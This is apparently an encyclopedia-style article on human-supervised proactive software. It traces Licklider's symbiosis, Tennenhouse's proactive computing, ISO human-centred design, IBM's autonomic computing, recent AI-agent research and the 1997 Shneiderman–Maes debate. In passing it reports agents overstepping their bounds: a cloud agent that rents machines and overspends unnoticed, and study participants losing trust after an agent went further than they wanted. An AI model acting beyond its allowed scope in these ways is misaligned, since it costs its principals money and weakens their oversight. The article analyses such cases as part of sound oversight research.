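# Human-supervised proactive software and human-centred system design

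## What human-centred and human-supervised mean

Human-supervised proactive software acts or makes suggestions on its own, based on what it senses or predicts, while a person sets its goals and limits, watches it and can step in. A modest example is a heating system that turns itself down when the family goes on holiday. A more ambitious program might read incoming mail overnight and have draft replies ready by morning. "Human-centred" has a less settled meaning. Some writers use it for a computer that depends on a person at every step, others for designing any system by starting with the people it will affect. People debating how far computers should act unasked use both terms, but do not always mean the same thing by them.

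### Symbiosis and the interactive computer

In 1960, people usually used a computer by preparing a complete problem, handing it over and waiting. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, illustrated the trouble with this procedure by describing a commander who tries to direct a battle with it. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. The battle is over before he receives the result, which is 20 feet of paper full of numbers that only suggest a tactic worth simulating.

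The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider headed the departments of psychoacoustics, engineering psychology and information systems research at Bolt, Beranek and Newman (Kita, 2003, *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*). He wanted people to be able to think with a machine as they would with a colleague. He called this partnership "symbiosis", a term from biology for unlike organisms that live in close dependence, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would do the routine work between decisions, such as searching, calculating, plotting graphs and testing models against data. Licklider had some evidence that this would help. He tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent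 of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. He spent hours, for example, plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious as soon as he had drawn them. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.

A large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person, so Licklider expected many users to share each machine. Engineers were already working on this, and Corbató (1962), describing an experimental system for the IBM 7090, presented time-sharing as a way to improve the interaction of man and machine. He ranked it as the third major change in a dozen years of computing. In October 1962 Licklider became the first head of the computer research programme at ARPA, the American defence research agency, according to the Computer History Museum's *Internet History of 1960s*. By the end of the decade the vocabulary had settled. Cluff (1969),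 in *Principles of Time Sharing*, a course text from IBM, treated "conversational" and "interactive" computing as synonyms for time-sharing. An interactive system in this sense responds to its user's commands at the user's pace, and waits between them.

Licklider was less attached to that arrangement than his reputation suggests. He thought a computer in the partnership might well propose a course of action, as the American air-defence system SAGE already did. He also noticed that people instruct each other by naming goals but had to instruct computers by listing every step, and he hoped that computers would come to accept goals too. He called symbiosis "probably not the ultimate paradigm" because he expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, after an interim that might last 10 years or 500. But he disliked systems whose designers had aimed at full automation,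 fallen short, and kept people on to do whatever the machinery could not, and he suggested calling them "humanly extended machines".

Forty years later David Tennenhouse argued that researchers could declare at least a partial victory for interactive computing and should turn to something else. He had directed the Information Technology Office at DARPA (ARPA's later name) and by May 2000 was a vice president and director of research at the chip maker Intel. In *Proactive Computing*, Tennenhouse (2000) called for computers that sense and change the physical world and respond faster than people can. People would supervise these computers, because he expected there to be too many of them, working too fast, for anyone to attend to each one. He showed the contrast on a two-by-two chart, with one axis running from office to field and the other from manual to autonomous. He labelled interactive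 computing human-centred and put it in the office and manual corner. He labelled proactive computing human-supervised and put it in the field and autonomous corner. The other two corners have no label. Most of today's software agents belong in one of these, the office and autonomous corner. These agents are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, and since about 2023 they have usually been language models that can use tools.

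### Two senses of "human-centred"

When Tennenhouse wrote of moving from human-centred to human-supervised computing, he used "human-centred" to describe how a finished system runs, with a person taking part in each cycle of its operation. Readers from design or ergonomics will find the idea of moving away from human-centredness odd, since their fields treat it as a virtue.

The design sense has an official definition. ISO, the international standards body, has kept a standard on the subject since 1999, and the edition in force is Part 210 of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), or ISO 9241-210 for short, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025. It defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make systems more usable by concentrating on their use and by applying what ergonomics and usability research have learned. Six principles go with the definition:

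- designers work from an explicit understanding of the users, their tasks and their surroundings;
- users take part throughout design and development;
- evaluation from the users' point of view drives the design;
- the team repeats the process until the result meets the requirements;
- the design covers the whole experience of use;
- the team combines several disciplines.

None of these requires a person to act in every cycle of the finished product. ISO lists process control systems among the things the standard covers, and these largely run themselves while operators watch. They are included because ISO uses "interactive" more broadly than Tennenhouse did. It defines an interactive system as any combination of hardware, software, services or people that users interact with to achieve their goals, so an operator who touches the controls twice in a night is still a user. ISO also preferred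 "human-centred" to "user-centred" to include people who are affected by a system but never use it.

Part of the human-centred design process is deciding how much to automate. ISO's *Human-centred design processes for interactive systems* (1999) made an appropriate allocation of function between users and technology one of its principles. Its successor, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2010), which ISO says received a minor revision in 2019, gave more detailed guidance. Designers should compare people and technology on reliability, speed, accuracy, strength, flexibility of response and cost. They should also weigh safety, the importance of finishing on time and user satisfaction, including long-term health and well-being. Representative users should generally take part in the decision, and the work left to people should make sense to them as a whole.

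Suppose designers spend some weeks with the night staff of a waterworks and find that two operators cannot watch forty pumps. They let software balance the pressure, leave the limits and alarms to the operators, try a prototype on the night shift and change it twice. The resulting system is human-supervised in Tennenhouse's sense and human-centred in ISO's. A program that waits for its user at every step and was designed without consulting users is neither. To this extent, "human-centred" and "human-supervised" are opposed only in wording.

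A supervised system can still fail ISO's test, most likely in the way Licklider complained of, by automating everything the technology can do and leaving people the rest. The 2010 edition warns that this is likely to produce an ineffective design. It adds that teams commonly underestimate how much people will have to do, and gives the example of a system meant to be fully automatic that ends up needing a good deal of human attention. Ergonomists have since turned to systems closer to those Tennenhouse wrote about. A presentation on ISO 9241-810, published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, covers robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems. It lists acceptable delay and the authority to decide or override among the matters to settle between such systems and people.

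Apart from terminology, the disagreement is about when designers can choose whether to automate. Under the ISO process, they decide function by function, after studying the people concerned, and may decide that a person should keep the job. Tennenhouse regarded the answer as fixed in advance for a large class of systems. He wrote that people must be taken out of the loop where a system has to respond faster than a person can, and that there are too many machines for people to attend to each one. Critics can accept these claims about speed and numbers and still ask whether a person who no longer takes part in each cycle understands enough to supervise, and whether the systems people use every day really leave no choice. These questions are at least partly factual, and defining "human-centred" will not settle them.

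### Who starts, and how far the system goes

Proactivity is also distinct from autonomy, though the two often occur together. A proactive system begins an action or makes a suggestion without being asked. Autonomy is how far a system goes before it needs a person again. Some systems are both proactive and autonomous, some are only one, and some are neither.

| | Needs a person after each step | Runs to the end unaided |
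|---|---|---|
| **Starts on request** | A word processor puts one letter on the screen for each keystroke. | A computer of 1960 runs a complete program that a user has handed in. |
| **Starts by itself** | A mail program detects a date in a message, offers to add it to the calendar and waits for a yes. | Antilock brakes detect that a wheel is about to lock and ease the pressure. |

Tennenhouse gives anti-lock brakes as an example of a faster-than-human system that was already on the road in large numbers, with what he called surprisingly good results. When the driver brakes, the system lowers the brake pressure without her asking and completes the correction before she could decide whether she wanted it.

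Tennenhouse's chart does not show whether the person or the system initiates the work, and it includes proactive systems only as autonomous ones. For software agents, this obscures the difference between proactivity and autonomy. A programmer who tells an agent to repair a fault and then leaves it alone for an hour is using a highly autonomous system that is not proactive. An assistant that keeps offering to tidy her files, and does nothing until she agrees, is proactive but has almost no autonomy. People's complaints about the two also differ, because an unwanted offer takes attention immediately, whereas unattended work may contain a mistake that nobody notices until later. We therefore cannot infer much about whether people can safely delegate from evidence that they dislike interruptions, or assume that they will welcome unrequested offers because delegation works well.

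### In the loop and above the loop

The loop in these phrases is the cycle in which a control process measures the present state, compares it with the desired state, chooses an action, carries it out and measures again. A person is in the loop when the cycle cannot finish without her, as when a program waits for her to read the screen, decide and press a key. Tennenhouse observed that designers of interactive computers had in this way locked their machines into operating at the same frequency as people.

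A person is above the loop (many writers say "on the loop") when the cycle finishes without her. She sets the policy that the cycle follows, such as a target, a limit or a list of forbidden actions, and intervenes only in exceptional cases. If she does not respond, for example because she is asleep, the system carries on, whereas it would stop if she were in the loop. This makes the position above the loop both attractive and dangerous.

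A supervisor may intervene when she notices something herself, which requires her to be paying attention, or when the system asks for her guidance. *Comparing autonomic and proactive computing* (Want, Pering and Tennenhouse, 2003) is mainly concerned with the second case, in which the user stays out of the loop as far as possible until a critical decision requires her guidance. This requires software that can tell a critical decision from a routine one. If it cannot, the supervisor may never learn that there was a decision to make.

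Want and colleagues distinguished human-supervised systems both from systems that a person controls and from completely automatic ones. Tennenhouse had been less strict in 2000, when he wrote of a movement towards human-supervised "or even unsupervised" computing. The difference between supervised and automatic systems is easily lost in practice, because a person above the loop who isn't watching, or who couldn't act in time, isn't really supervising.

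### One house, three heating systems

Want and colleagues explained supervision using two home central heating systems, one timed and one anticipatory. A house with only a switch is a useful baseline for both.

With the switch, a person turns the boiler on when she feels cold and off when she feels warm. She starts every action, and only she can stop it. She needs to know only whether she is comfortable and whether she has left the boiler running. She is in the loop, so the heating responds only as fast as she does, and she has to be there to work the switch. The house is cold when she wakes up and when she comes home, and if she forgets to turn the boiler off, it heats empty rooms all day.

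The timed system has settings for morning, day, evening and night. At six in the morning the clock starts the heating, following an instruction that someone in the household gave perhaps a year before, and a thermostat then holds the temperature by turning the boiler on and off. Normally nobody notices. Anyone who feels hot or cold can override the setting at any time, and Want and colleagues mention an impending energy crisis as another reason to do so. The household has moved above the loop. Its members can forget about the boiler, but someone must know that a schedule exists, roughly what it is, and how to override it. Want and colleagues offered this as a present-day example of a human-supervised system. It is one, though it is barely proactive, because the clock only carries out an instruction that somebody gave it.

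Want and colleagues' anticipating system adds a network of sensors and access to the family's calendar. It could then keep rooms at different temperatures, delay heating when a parent works late and turn the heating down for a holiday. This system starts the action itself, based on an inference about where people will be, without anyone asking for that particular change. The family can still override it, provided the designers have kept the control.

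However, knowing that one is cold is no longer enough to correct the heating. Suppose the calendar shows a meeting until eight, but the meeting is cancelled and the parent comes home at half past five to a cold house. Turning up the dial warms the house that evening but does not correct the calendar, so if the entry repeats every Tuesday, the house will be cold again next week. To prevent that, she has to know that the heating follows the calendar and which entry is wrong. A grandmother who is staying for the week and appears in nobody's calendar is worse off, because she may not know that there is anything to override. She is one of the people ISO had in mind, affected by a system that she does not use.

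Each step from the switch to the calendar takes work away from the household but adds to what a person must understand to intervene well. Heating is an easy case because people can feel the error, it builds up slowly, a single dial corrects it, and an hour's mistake does little harm. By contrast, a user cannot take back a wrong reply that a mail program has sent. Want and colleagues acknowledged that more complex systems would be a challenge, since most decisions are not a choice between too hot and too cold.

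### Three positions

Tennenhouse and others who favour proactive computing hold that people should set the policy and handle exceptions where machines are too fast or too numerous for people to attend to every step. Defenders of direct control instead want users to keep starting and steering the action themselves through direct manipulation, which means using visible objects and quick, reversible steps. A third group favours mixed initiative, in which either the person or the system can take the next step, and would choose the level of automation separately for each task.

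## The case for making people supervisors

In *Proactive Computing*, Tennenhouse begins the argument for putting people above the loop with an estimate that the world would acquire about 150 million new laptops, desktops and servers in 2000, out of at least eight billion new processors of all kinds. These computers therefore made up less than 2 per cent of the total. Nearly all the other processors were embedded in objects and interacted with their physical surroundings rather than with people. Historically, these embedded processors had lacked network connections, so the data they gathered stayed where it was and their programs were hard to change.

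Tennenhouse looked ahead to a world in which cheap networking had connected so many computers that they outnumbered people by a hundred or a thousand to one. He wanted computer scientists to work out what the "excess" computers should do. He divided the research into "getting physical", "getting real" and "getting out".

### Three moves away from the desktop

Getting physical means connecting computers to sensors that measure the world and actuators that change it. Office software mostly works on information that people type in, whereas a network of sensors collects its own. Tennenhouse imagined that a sensor detecting something of interest could send a small program to its neighbours, and perhaps to the servers that normally control it, to give them new tasks. He also wanted these networks to keep a chain of evidence for each reading, so that someone could trace a conclusion back to the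 original measurements. A supervisor who was absent when a system acted would need such a record.

"Getting real" means responding faster than people can. The main difficulty is feedback. The actuators change the same conditions the sensors measure, so an error in one cycle affects the next. Engineers had a large body of theory about feedback, but few computer science students learned any of it. Tennenhouse suggested simulations that run ahead of the real system to predict its behaviour, and looser controls that keep a process within safe bounds and leave the details to statistical methods.

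Getting out means moving people from the loop into "supervisory and policy-making roles". But in robotics, some remotely supervised vehicles needed more human participation than vehicles with people on board. DARPA had begun programmes aimed at having unmanned vehicles outnumber their supervisors. Tennenhouse thought software could go much further, and considered millions of active "knowbots", or software agents, per user "not unreasonable". He asked what sort of interface a person would need to supervise so many, but did not propose one.

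By 2003 Intel had seven design principles for proactive systems, which Want and colleagues listed as connecting with the physical world, deep networking, macro-processing, dealing with uncertainty, anticipation, closing the control loop, and making systems personal. Several restate ideas from the 2000 article. Deep networking, for example, extends the internet from offices and homes down to embedded processors, and closing the control loop means reacting to physical events without waiting for a person.

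Anticipation makes a system fully proactive. Want and colleagues expected systems to predict people's needs from their circumstances, especially their location, and from statistical patterns in their behaviour. A system could also fetch data before anyone asked for it. One of Intel's prototypes, the Personal Server, was a pocket-sized storage device that had no screen and used nearby displays instead. It was meant to predict from its owner's habits which data she would want next.

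### The argument step by step

Tennenhouse never set out his argument formally, but its steps are easy to recover:

1. Networked computers will outnumber people by a hundred or a thousand to one.
2. Many of these computers must respond faster than a person can.
3. People have no more attention to give than they had before.
4. People therefore cannot take part in each cycle of most computers' operation.
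5. People should nevertheless decide what the computers are for.
6. People should therefore set policy, and step in only by exception.

Computers can be too numerous or too fast for people to control directly, and either problem is enough on its own. Even one set of antilock brakes acts too quickly for a driver to direct each step. Thermometers are slow, but an owner with a thousand of them could not attend to each one. The problem of speed remains even if computers never become that numerous.

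A person who is awake for 16 hours has 57,600 seconds of attention to divide. If she owns a thousand machines and spends all day attending to them, each gets about 58 seconds. With a hundred machines, each would get nearly ten minutes, which is still far too little for anything that needs her at every step. A million software agents would get about six hundredths of a second each. In the abstract of a 2003 talk at Cambridge, Tennenhouse concluded that the interactive model "will not scale".

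However, supervision takes attention too. Suppose each machine needs a two-minute decision from its owner once a month. A thousand machines would then take a little over an hour of her day, which she might accept, but a million would take more than 1,100 hours a day. Moving people above the loop therefore works at Tennenhouse's larger numbers only if each machine needs decisions less often as the number of machines grows. That depends on how often the machines encounter situations their policies do not cover. Tennenhouse assumes these will be rare enough but gives no evidence for it.

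He also said little about why people should remain in charge, beyond asking for technologies that "sustain human control". Want and colleagues gave a practical reason. They considered handing everything over to "pure artificial intelligence", judged that this would not be possible in the near future, and so kept people available for critical decisions. This reason gets weaker as artificial intelligence improves. Those who want people to keep supervising very capable software need a different reason, such as people's right to decide what others, including machines, do in their name.

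### IBM's self-managing computers

IBM's researchers came closer to a working design than Tennenhouse, who described a research agenda. They started from a shortage of experts, which could arise in a single data centre whether or not computers outnumbered people elsewhere. In a manifesto published in October 2001, the company warned that the complexity of software had become the industry's main obstacle to progress. Some applications ran to tens of millions of lines of code, and a large database could have hundreds of settings that few people knew how to adjust. Diagnosing a serious fault could take a team of programmers several weeks.

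IBM's remedy was "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious thought. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described computer systems that manage themselves according to an administrator's goals. Such systems would configure themselves, improve their own performance, repair faults and defend themselves against attack.

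The basic unit of the design is a resource, such as a server or a database, together with a program called the autonomic manager. The manager repeatedly monitors the resource and its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes the plan. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge about the system. The administrator supplies the policy, which consists of goals and constraints. She may write it as rules or as a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes so that the manager can weigh, say, speed against cost. Either way, the policy specifies the result she wants, and the manager determines how to achieve it.

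Suppose an online shop runs ten web servers, each at 70 per cent of its capacity. The policy requires every server to stay below 75 per cent so that pages load quickly. It allows the managing software to rent up to two extra servers but forbids it to alter the customer database. One server fails at 3:10 a.m.

The manager detects in its monitoring step that the server has stopped responding. Its analysis shows that nine servers now share the work of ten, so each is at about 78 per cent, which breaks the policy. It plans to rent one server, copy the shop's software onto it and send it a tenth of the traffic. It executes this plan and returns to monitoring, which confirms that all ten servers are back at 70 per cent. The administrator is asleep throughout and reads about it in the morning.

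If three servers had failed, the two replacements that the policy allows would have left nine machines at 78 per cent, and the manager could not have met its target without breaking the policy. Kephart and Chess expected a system overloaded in this way to explain the problem to its human operators and offer them alternatives. The administrator would have had to choose between spending more and letting the shop run slowly until morning. This is a critical decision as Want and colleagues use the term, and the manager can detect it because the policy is explicit and the loads are easy to measure.

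Kephart and Chess give the example of a faulty upgrade to an accounting system. The upgrade introduces five new modules, and within minutes automatic tests find errors in the output of three, such as $1,102.98 appearing as $102.98. The system immediately goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then studies the log files and the dependencies between the modules, and infers that only one of the three is faulty. It reports this to a software developer, who corrects the module for a later upgrade. A person still does the repair, but the system has already limited the damage and found the likely cause.

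They expected administrators to give up control gradually. At first, automatic functions would only collect information to support human decisions. Later they would suggest courses of action. As the technology improved and people came to trust it, systems would begin to make and carry out lower-level decisions themselves, leaving people with fewer decisions, mostly at a higher level. An administrator could thus compare a system's advice with her own judgement for some time before letting it act.

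Kephart and Chess conceded that autonomic systems would reduce the number of human errors but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in the goals. Suppose the shop's administrator types 57 per cent instead of 75 and sets no limit on rentals. Although every component works correctly, the manager will rent three servers that the shop does not need and go on paying for them until someone checks the bill. Kephart and Chess expected such mistakes to be very difficult to trace, because a policy affects a system's behaviour only indirectly. They also pointed out that an attacker who altered the policy would have the same leverage over the system as the administrator. They wanted autonomic systems to check their goals for inconsistent or dangerous instructions, but this check would not catch the administrator's mistake, because a target of 57 per cent is neither inconsistent nor dangerous.

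Diagnosis remained difficult for longer than they may have hoped. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing: Can LLMs Make It a Reality?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the design on a demonstration shop that sells socks. They gave each component of the shop a language-model agent and added another agent above them to divide up broad goals, such as keeping the total delay below 200 milliseconds. They then introduced faults on purpose. The system reached the third of five levels on their scale of autonomy. It detected problems and carried out specific instructions well, but was weaker at finding causes and fixing them. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so this result is better evidence of which part of the cycle is hard than of what current agents can do.

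### What large numbers justify

Tennenhouse's figures for 2000 do not by themselves support his forecast. A hundred computers for each of the world's roughly six billion people would have meant 600 billion machines. At eight billion a year, with none ever thrown away, manufacturers would have needed 75 years to make them, and 750 years to reach a thousand each. The forecast therefore depended on rapid growth in production and on networks reaching almost every processor. In 2003 Want and colleagues wrote that the typical American owned "many tens" of computers, including those inside consumer electronics. Intel later replaced proactive computing with a vision it called Essential Computing, and the company's statement, in Experientia's *Intel’s Essential Computing vision*, mentions only "dozens of devices" in daily life. Tennenhouse was less accurate about robots, which he thought might outnumber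 people by thousands to one within a decade.

His argument from numbers was stronger for software agents. Someone who already has one agent can start a hundred more without buying a hundred more machines, although each uses some computing power while it runs. The number of agents per person therefore isn't limited by how quickly factories can make devices, and the argument can apply even to a single programmer who owns only three.

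But large numbers of devices do not necessarily call for proactive software. One switch can turn off all the lights in an office building. Sensible defaults help too, because a device that works properly as delivered needs no decisions from its owner. Tennenhouse proposed that a user could send a single query to all the sensors around her, as she would to a database, and the network would divide it up and combine the answers. The user starts that exchange, however many machines take part. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, takes a similar approach. An engineer can ask for three copies of a program, and the software replaces any copy that fails. She is out of the loop when this happens, but the software is only maintaining what she asked for.

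Grouping and defaults work less well for problems that nobody knows about. The owner of a thousand pumps cannot ask about the one that is about to fail, because she does not know which one it is. Want and colleagues described such a case in Labscape, a project to fit a microbiology laboratory with sensors that track staff, equipment and chemicals. Scientists sometimes contaminate one chemical with another, or forget to write down a step of an experiment and so do not think to ask the computer to record it. Labscape would record every step without a request, and could warn of possible contamination.

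So large numbers of processors require some initiative from machines, but often no more than a record or a warning. They are a much weaker reason for software to guess what a person wants and act on the guess. Tennenhouse included such software in his programme, although his 2003 talk was fairly cautious, saying that computers would anticipate people's needs and only "sometimes" act on their behalf. The case for this part of the programme depends on how often the guesses are right and how much harm a wrong one does, neither of which can be worked out from the number of processors. John S. Edwards, who reviewed Tennenhouse's article for *Computing Reviews*, thought that the agenda deserved close attention but could not guess why Tennenhouse called it "proactive". He had a point, since computers can be connected to the world and respond quickly without anticipating anybody's wishes.

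### The same case for AI agents

The argument has returned with language-model agents. Its fullest recent version is *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), by Ian Foster, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago. Foster argues that commands stop working as a way to control software when agents run continuously, in large numbers, on goals that may take days to reach. One person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but not hundreds. With hundreds, she must decide which agents to look at, and she needs rules for when an agent should stop and ask. Questions take up her time, but an agent that decides alone may make an error she cannot undo.

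This is close to Tennenhouse's reasoning, with agents in place of embedded processors, but Foster also identifies a difference that makes supervision harder. In Kubernetes, a developer writes the rules for correcting a fault before the software runs, and other people can inspect and test them. An agent given a goal in ordinary language works out what to do as it goes along, so nobody can check its plan in advance. Tennenhouse expected people to give up control of individual actions but keep control of the policy. With Foster's agents, people also give up much of the policy, while still controlling the goals, budget and permissions.

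Foster illustrates the danger with an agent that looks after a company's cloud computers. When it detects something unusual, it rents machines and runs diagnostic tools, and nobody sees the cost until it has overspent. To prevent this, he proposes small, trusted programs outside the agent, such as a spending control that blocks a purchase whatever the agent has decided. An engineer can thoroughly test a spending control, but not every plan an agent might produce. Foster acknowledges that the parts exist but that nobody has yet built them into a complete system for agents. His argument is conceptual, and he reports no trials of people supervising agents in this way.

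Other researchers are motivated by idle computers rather than overloaded people. *Proactive Agent* (2024) made an early case for language-model agents that begin tasks on their own after observing a user's surroundings. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, add that a computer left unused at night could prepare the next day's work. In their example, a researcher is busy with her main experiments at nine in the evening. The agent waits until she has finished with the processors, then runs supporting experiments she has overlooked and drafts a summary for her to review.

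Proactive software is attractive because it can work cheaply while the user sleeps, but her time the next morning is more valuable. Oh and colleagues recognise that unrequested work can take more effort to review and correct than it is worth. When they asked 30 people to respond to scenarios, participants often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted work done overnight even when it needed correction. Their trust fell sharply after an agent had once gone further than they wanted, even though the result was correct. The study was small and used imagined situations, but it suggests that users may refuse to let an agent do more even after it has saved them work.

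Tennenhouse assumed that people's attention would stay the same while computers multiplied. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that long use of AI systems weakens the mental skills that oversight requires, so supervisors may also become less able to use the attention they have. If they are right, people who move above the loop gradually become worse at supervising, which was the reason for moving them. Theirs is a position paper, so the claim needs testing against studies of people at work.

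Another question is who is responsible when a supervised system does harm. Tennenhouse noted that computers with authority to decide for people raise problems of "delegation, safety, and accountability", but placed these outside the scope of his article. In 2026 Foster also left governance and accountability largely to others, though he wanted systems to keep the logs and enforce the limits that an investigator or regulator would need. He also asked who is responsible when one agent passes a task to another and the second fails, but left the question open.

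## The case for keeping users in direct control

Tennenhouse left accountability for others to work out. Ben Shneiderman, who headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, saw it as the main reason to keep users in direct control. In 1997 he held two public debates on the matter with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who built software agents and had helped to found Firefly, a company that sold them. The first was in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces, and the second was in March at CHI 97, a conference on human-computer interaction in Atlanta. Excerpts appeared later that year as Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). The two had already shared a panel on "uniting agents and direct manipulation", Riecken, Maes and colleagues' *Dealing with complexity* (1995).

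### Direct manipulation and the FilmFinder

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for a style that several successful programs already shared. *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, his paper from the year of the debate, lists three features of this style. The objects and actions that matter to users stay visible. Users point at things or press labelled buttons instead of typing commands. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and users see its effect at once. Dragging a file into a folder is a familiar example.

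At the January debate Shneiderman showed a video of the FilmFinder, a program for choosing a film. The screen shows about 1,500 films as coloured points. A point's horizontal position shows the film's year, its height shows the film's popularity in video shops, and its colour shows the type of film. To find a recent, popular drama that is not too long, a user drags a slider to remove the long films, presses the button for drama, and zooms in on the corner with the recent, popular films. Once fewer than 25 films remain, their titles appear, and the user can click on one to read a description and the names of the actors.

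The display responds to each movement of a slider within 100 milliseconds, so it seems to move with the user's hand. She learns what a slider does by dragging it, and if she has removed too much, she drags it back. She never has to compose a query or guess how the program will interpret one. If the screen goes blank, she knows which restriction emptied it.

Shneiderman's second example came from Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice. The screen plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. It showed that many cases had taken longer than the 25 days the rules allowed. It also showed some odd lines, which his team first took for a fault in the program. Clicking on them revealed that police had brought in all these young people on one day, in one county, for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program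 an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

This partly solves the problem of the owner who cannot ask which of her thousand pumps is about to fail. If she can see them all on one screen, she may notice one that differs from the rest. But she has to be looking at the time, and the fault has to affect something the designer chose to plot.

### Responsibility, blame and emergencies

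Shneiderman told the audience that responsibility would be the central issue. When someone later asked how much autonomous behaviour he would accept, he said "responsibility" three times. He reasoned that people can predict what their next action will do if they can see what they are acting on and what their last action did. He argued that they then feel in control, accept responsibility for the result and enjoy having achieved it.

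Users find it harder to predict what a system will do when it adapts to them. Some designers at the time proposed menus that would change as users became more proficient. Shneiderman objected that users would have to stop and see what had happened, and might not know how to restore the old menu or what would change next. Asking for their consent first would help, but the question might interrupt their work and annoy them. Proactive software therefore risks either surprising users or interrupting them.

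Shneiderman liked automation that users set up themselves, such as cruise control, car radios that store a station when the driver holds down a button, and software that runs a job at a scheduled time. By this standard, the timed heating system is acceptable because someone in the household set it, but the system that reads the family calendar is not. He was more doubtful about programs that work out what to automate by watching. Eager, an experimental program, looked for repetition in a user's actions. When it found some, it displayed a small smiling cat and offered to finish the job. Its designer tested it with seven people on two tasks. Shneiderman called the result encouraging but said the approach had proved difficult to generalise.

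His second complaint was about language. He said he could produce numerous articles from the popular press that made the computer seem active and responsible, although in his view either programmers or operators cause computer failures. Shneiderman was concerned with what designers and users believe about responsibility. He thought that designers who call a program "smart" tend to leave out the controls. An artificial intelligence researcher had told him that decades of work on automatic planning had come to little because designers would deliver a system and users would immediately ask to change settings that weren't in the interface.

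Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was itself a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat used it to photograph CHI 97, and almost all his pictures came out blurred. He did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera, and thought that Wexelblat and the manufacturer might share it. The incident supports Shneiderman's point that people need some knowledge to use automatic devices well. It also suggests that responsibility can be hard to place even when a device follows one simple rule.

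At the January debate, an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, and remarked that users are very good at making mistakes. Shneiderman answered from supervisory control, the engineering study of people who direct and monitor automatic systems. He said that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do in an emergency are likely to switch it off, even if it could have helped them. He also said that people in an emergency cannot solve problems and can do only what they have rehearsed. He mentioned pilots and nuclear control room staff but gave no figures. If he was right, automation should be simple and predictable and people should be trained to use it, but systems such as the autopilot need not be removed.

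### What Maes replied

Maes defined a software agent as a program that is tailored to its user's habits and interests, acts on its own initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the user's interests change. Letizia, an agent from her laboratory, tracked what a person read on the web and scanned the pages linked from the current one. If a keen scuba diver opened an entertainment site, Letizia might point out its pages about diving in Florida.

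Shneiderman claimed that people should see all the possibilities and choose among them. Maes replied that there was now too much to show. Twenty years earlier, every file on a computer was where its user had put it, and nothing changed unless the user changed it. But many people had built the web, it changed continuously, and Maes did not believe that anyone could draw a useful picture of it. She was largely right about the web. Most people came to use it through search engines, which do not show all of it. But search engines do not support her case for software that acts on its own initiative, because the user still types the query.

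Shneiderman held that people want control and a sense of accomplishment, and the CHI 97 press release (1997) put this claim at the centre of his case. Maes answered that nobody wants this for every task. She said she would not repair her car even if the engine had a perfect interface. She told the mechanic what to fix and did not mind losing control of the details, as long as the work was satisfactory and saved her time. She admitted she would never learn about cars this way, but she preferred to learn about other things. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worry that supervisors lose the skills they need for oversight. This is harder to dismiss in the same way, because a car owner does not have to supervise the mechanic's work.

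Maes's comparison with a mechanic supports delegating work to software, but not letting software start the work itself, because the car's owner asks for the repair. A mechanic who worked on her car without being asked, because he had inferred that the brakes were worn, would be closer to proactive software. Maes made a better case for initiative when she said that people choosing a film sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" and wait for a suggestion instead of adjusting sliders.

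Maes also denied that agents compete with direct manipulation. An agent uses an application as a person does, and the person still needs a good interface for whatever the agent fails to predict. She imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent learns the user's taste and highlights parts of the display. The user loses nothing because every film stays on the screen, as it would not if the agent removed films it expected the user to dislike. Maes had made a stronger claim in her position statement for Atlanta, printed in Maes, Shneiderman and Miller's *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (1997). She wrote that for untrained users direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation", with people and agents both starting communication and carrying out tasks.

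Maes conceded the point about emergencies. She had chosen work in which errors do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. If an agent suggests the wrong web page, the user ignores it. Even in Kasbah, a marketplace her group tried with 200 people, in which agents bought and sold for their owners, the possible loss was small. An owner could tell an agent to sell a U2 album for $12, to go no lower than $9 and to take up to two months, so the most she could lose was $3 off her asking price. This restriction protects Maes's own agents from Shneiderman's objection, but it does much less to protect the proactive systems that Tennenhouse wanted to control physical processes, where mistakes can do serious harm.

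### Where they agreed

By the end Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He distinguished the interface, which users want to predict and control, from what happens "below the table". When a user saves a file, the computer finds disk space for it and may compress it, but the user sees only that the file is saved and can be opened again. A car's engine adjusts itself to temperature and fuel mixture, but the driver just turns the key and presses the accelerator. Shneiderman did not object to programs that adapt in this way, as long as users can still predict what the programs will do.

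Firefly recommended films and music by comparing its users' tastes. Shneiderman had searched its website for the agents and found only a pleasant direct-manipulation interface. Maes agreed that the most successful agents were almost invisible. She also said that users must understand what an agent does and be able to take over or bypass it. Shneiderman liked her slide on the subject so much that he said he might have written it himself.

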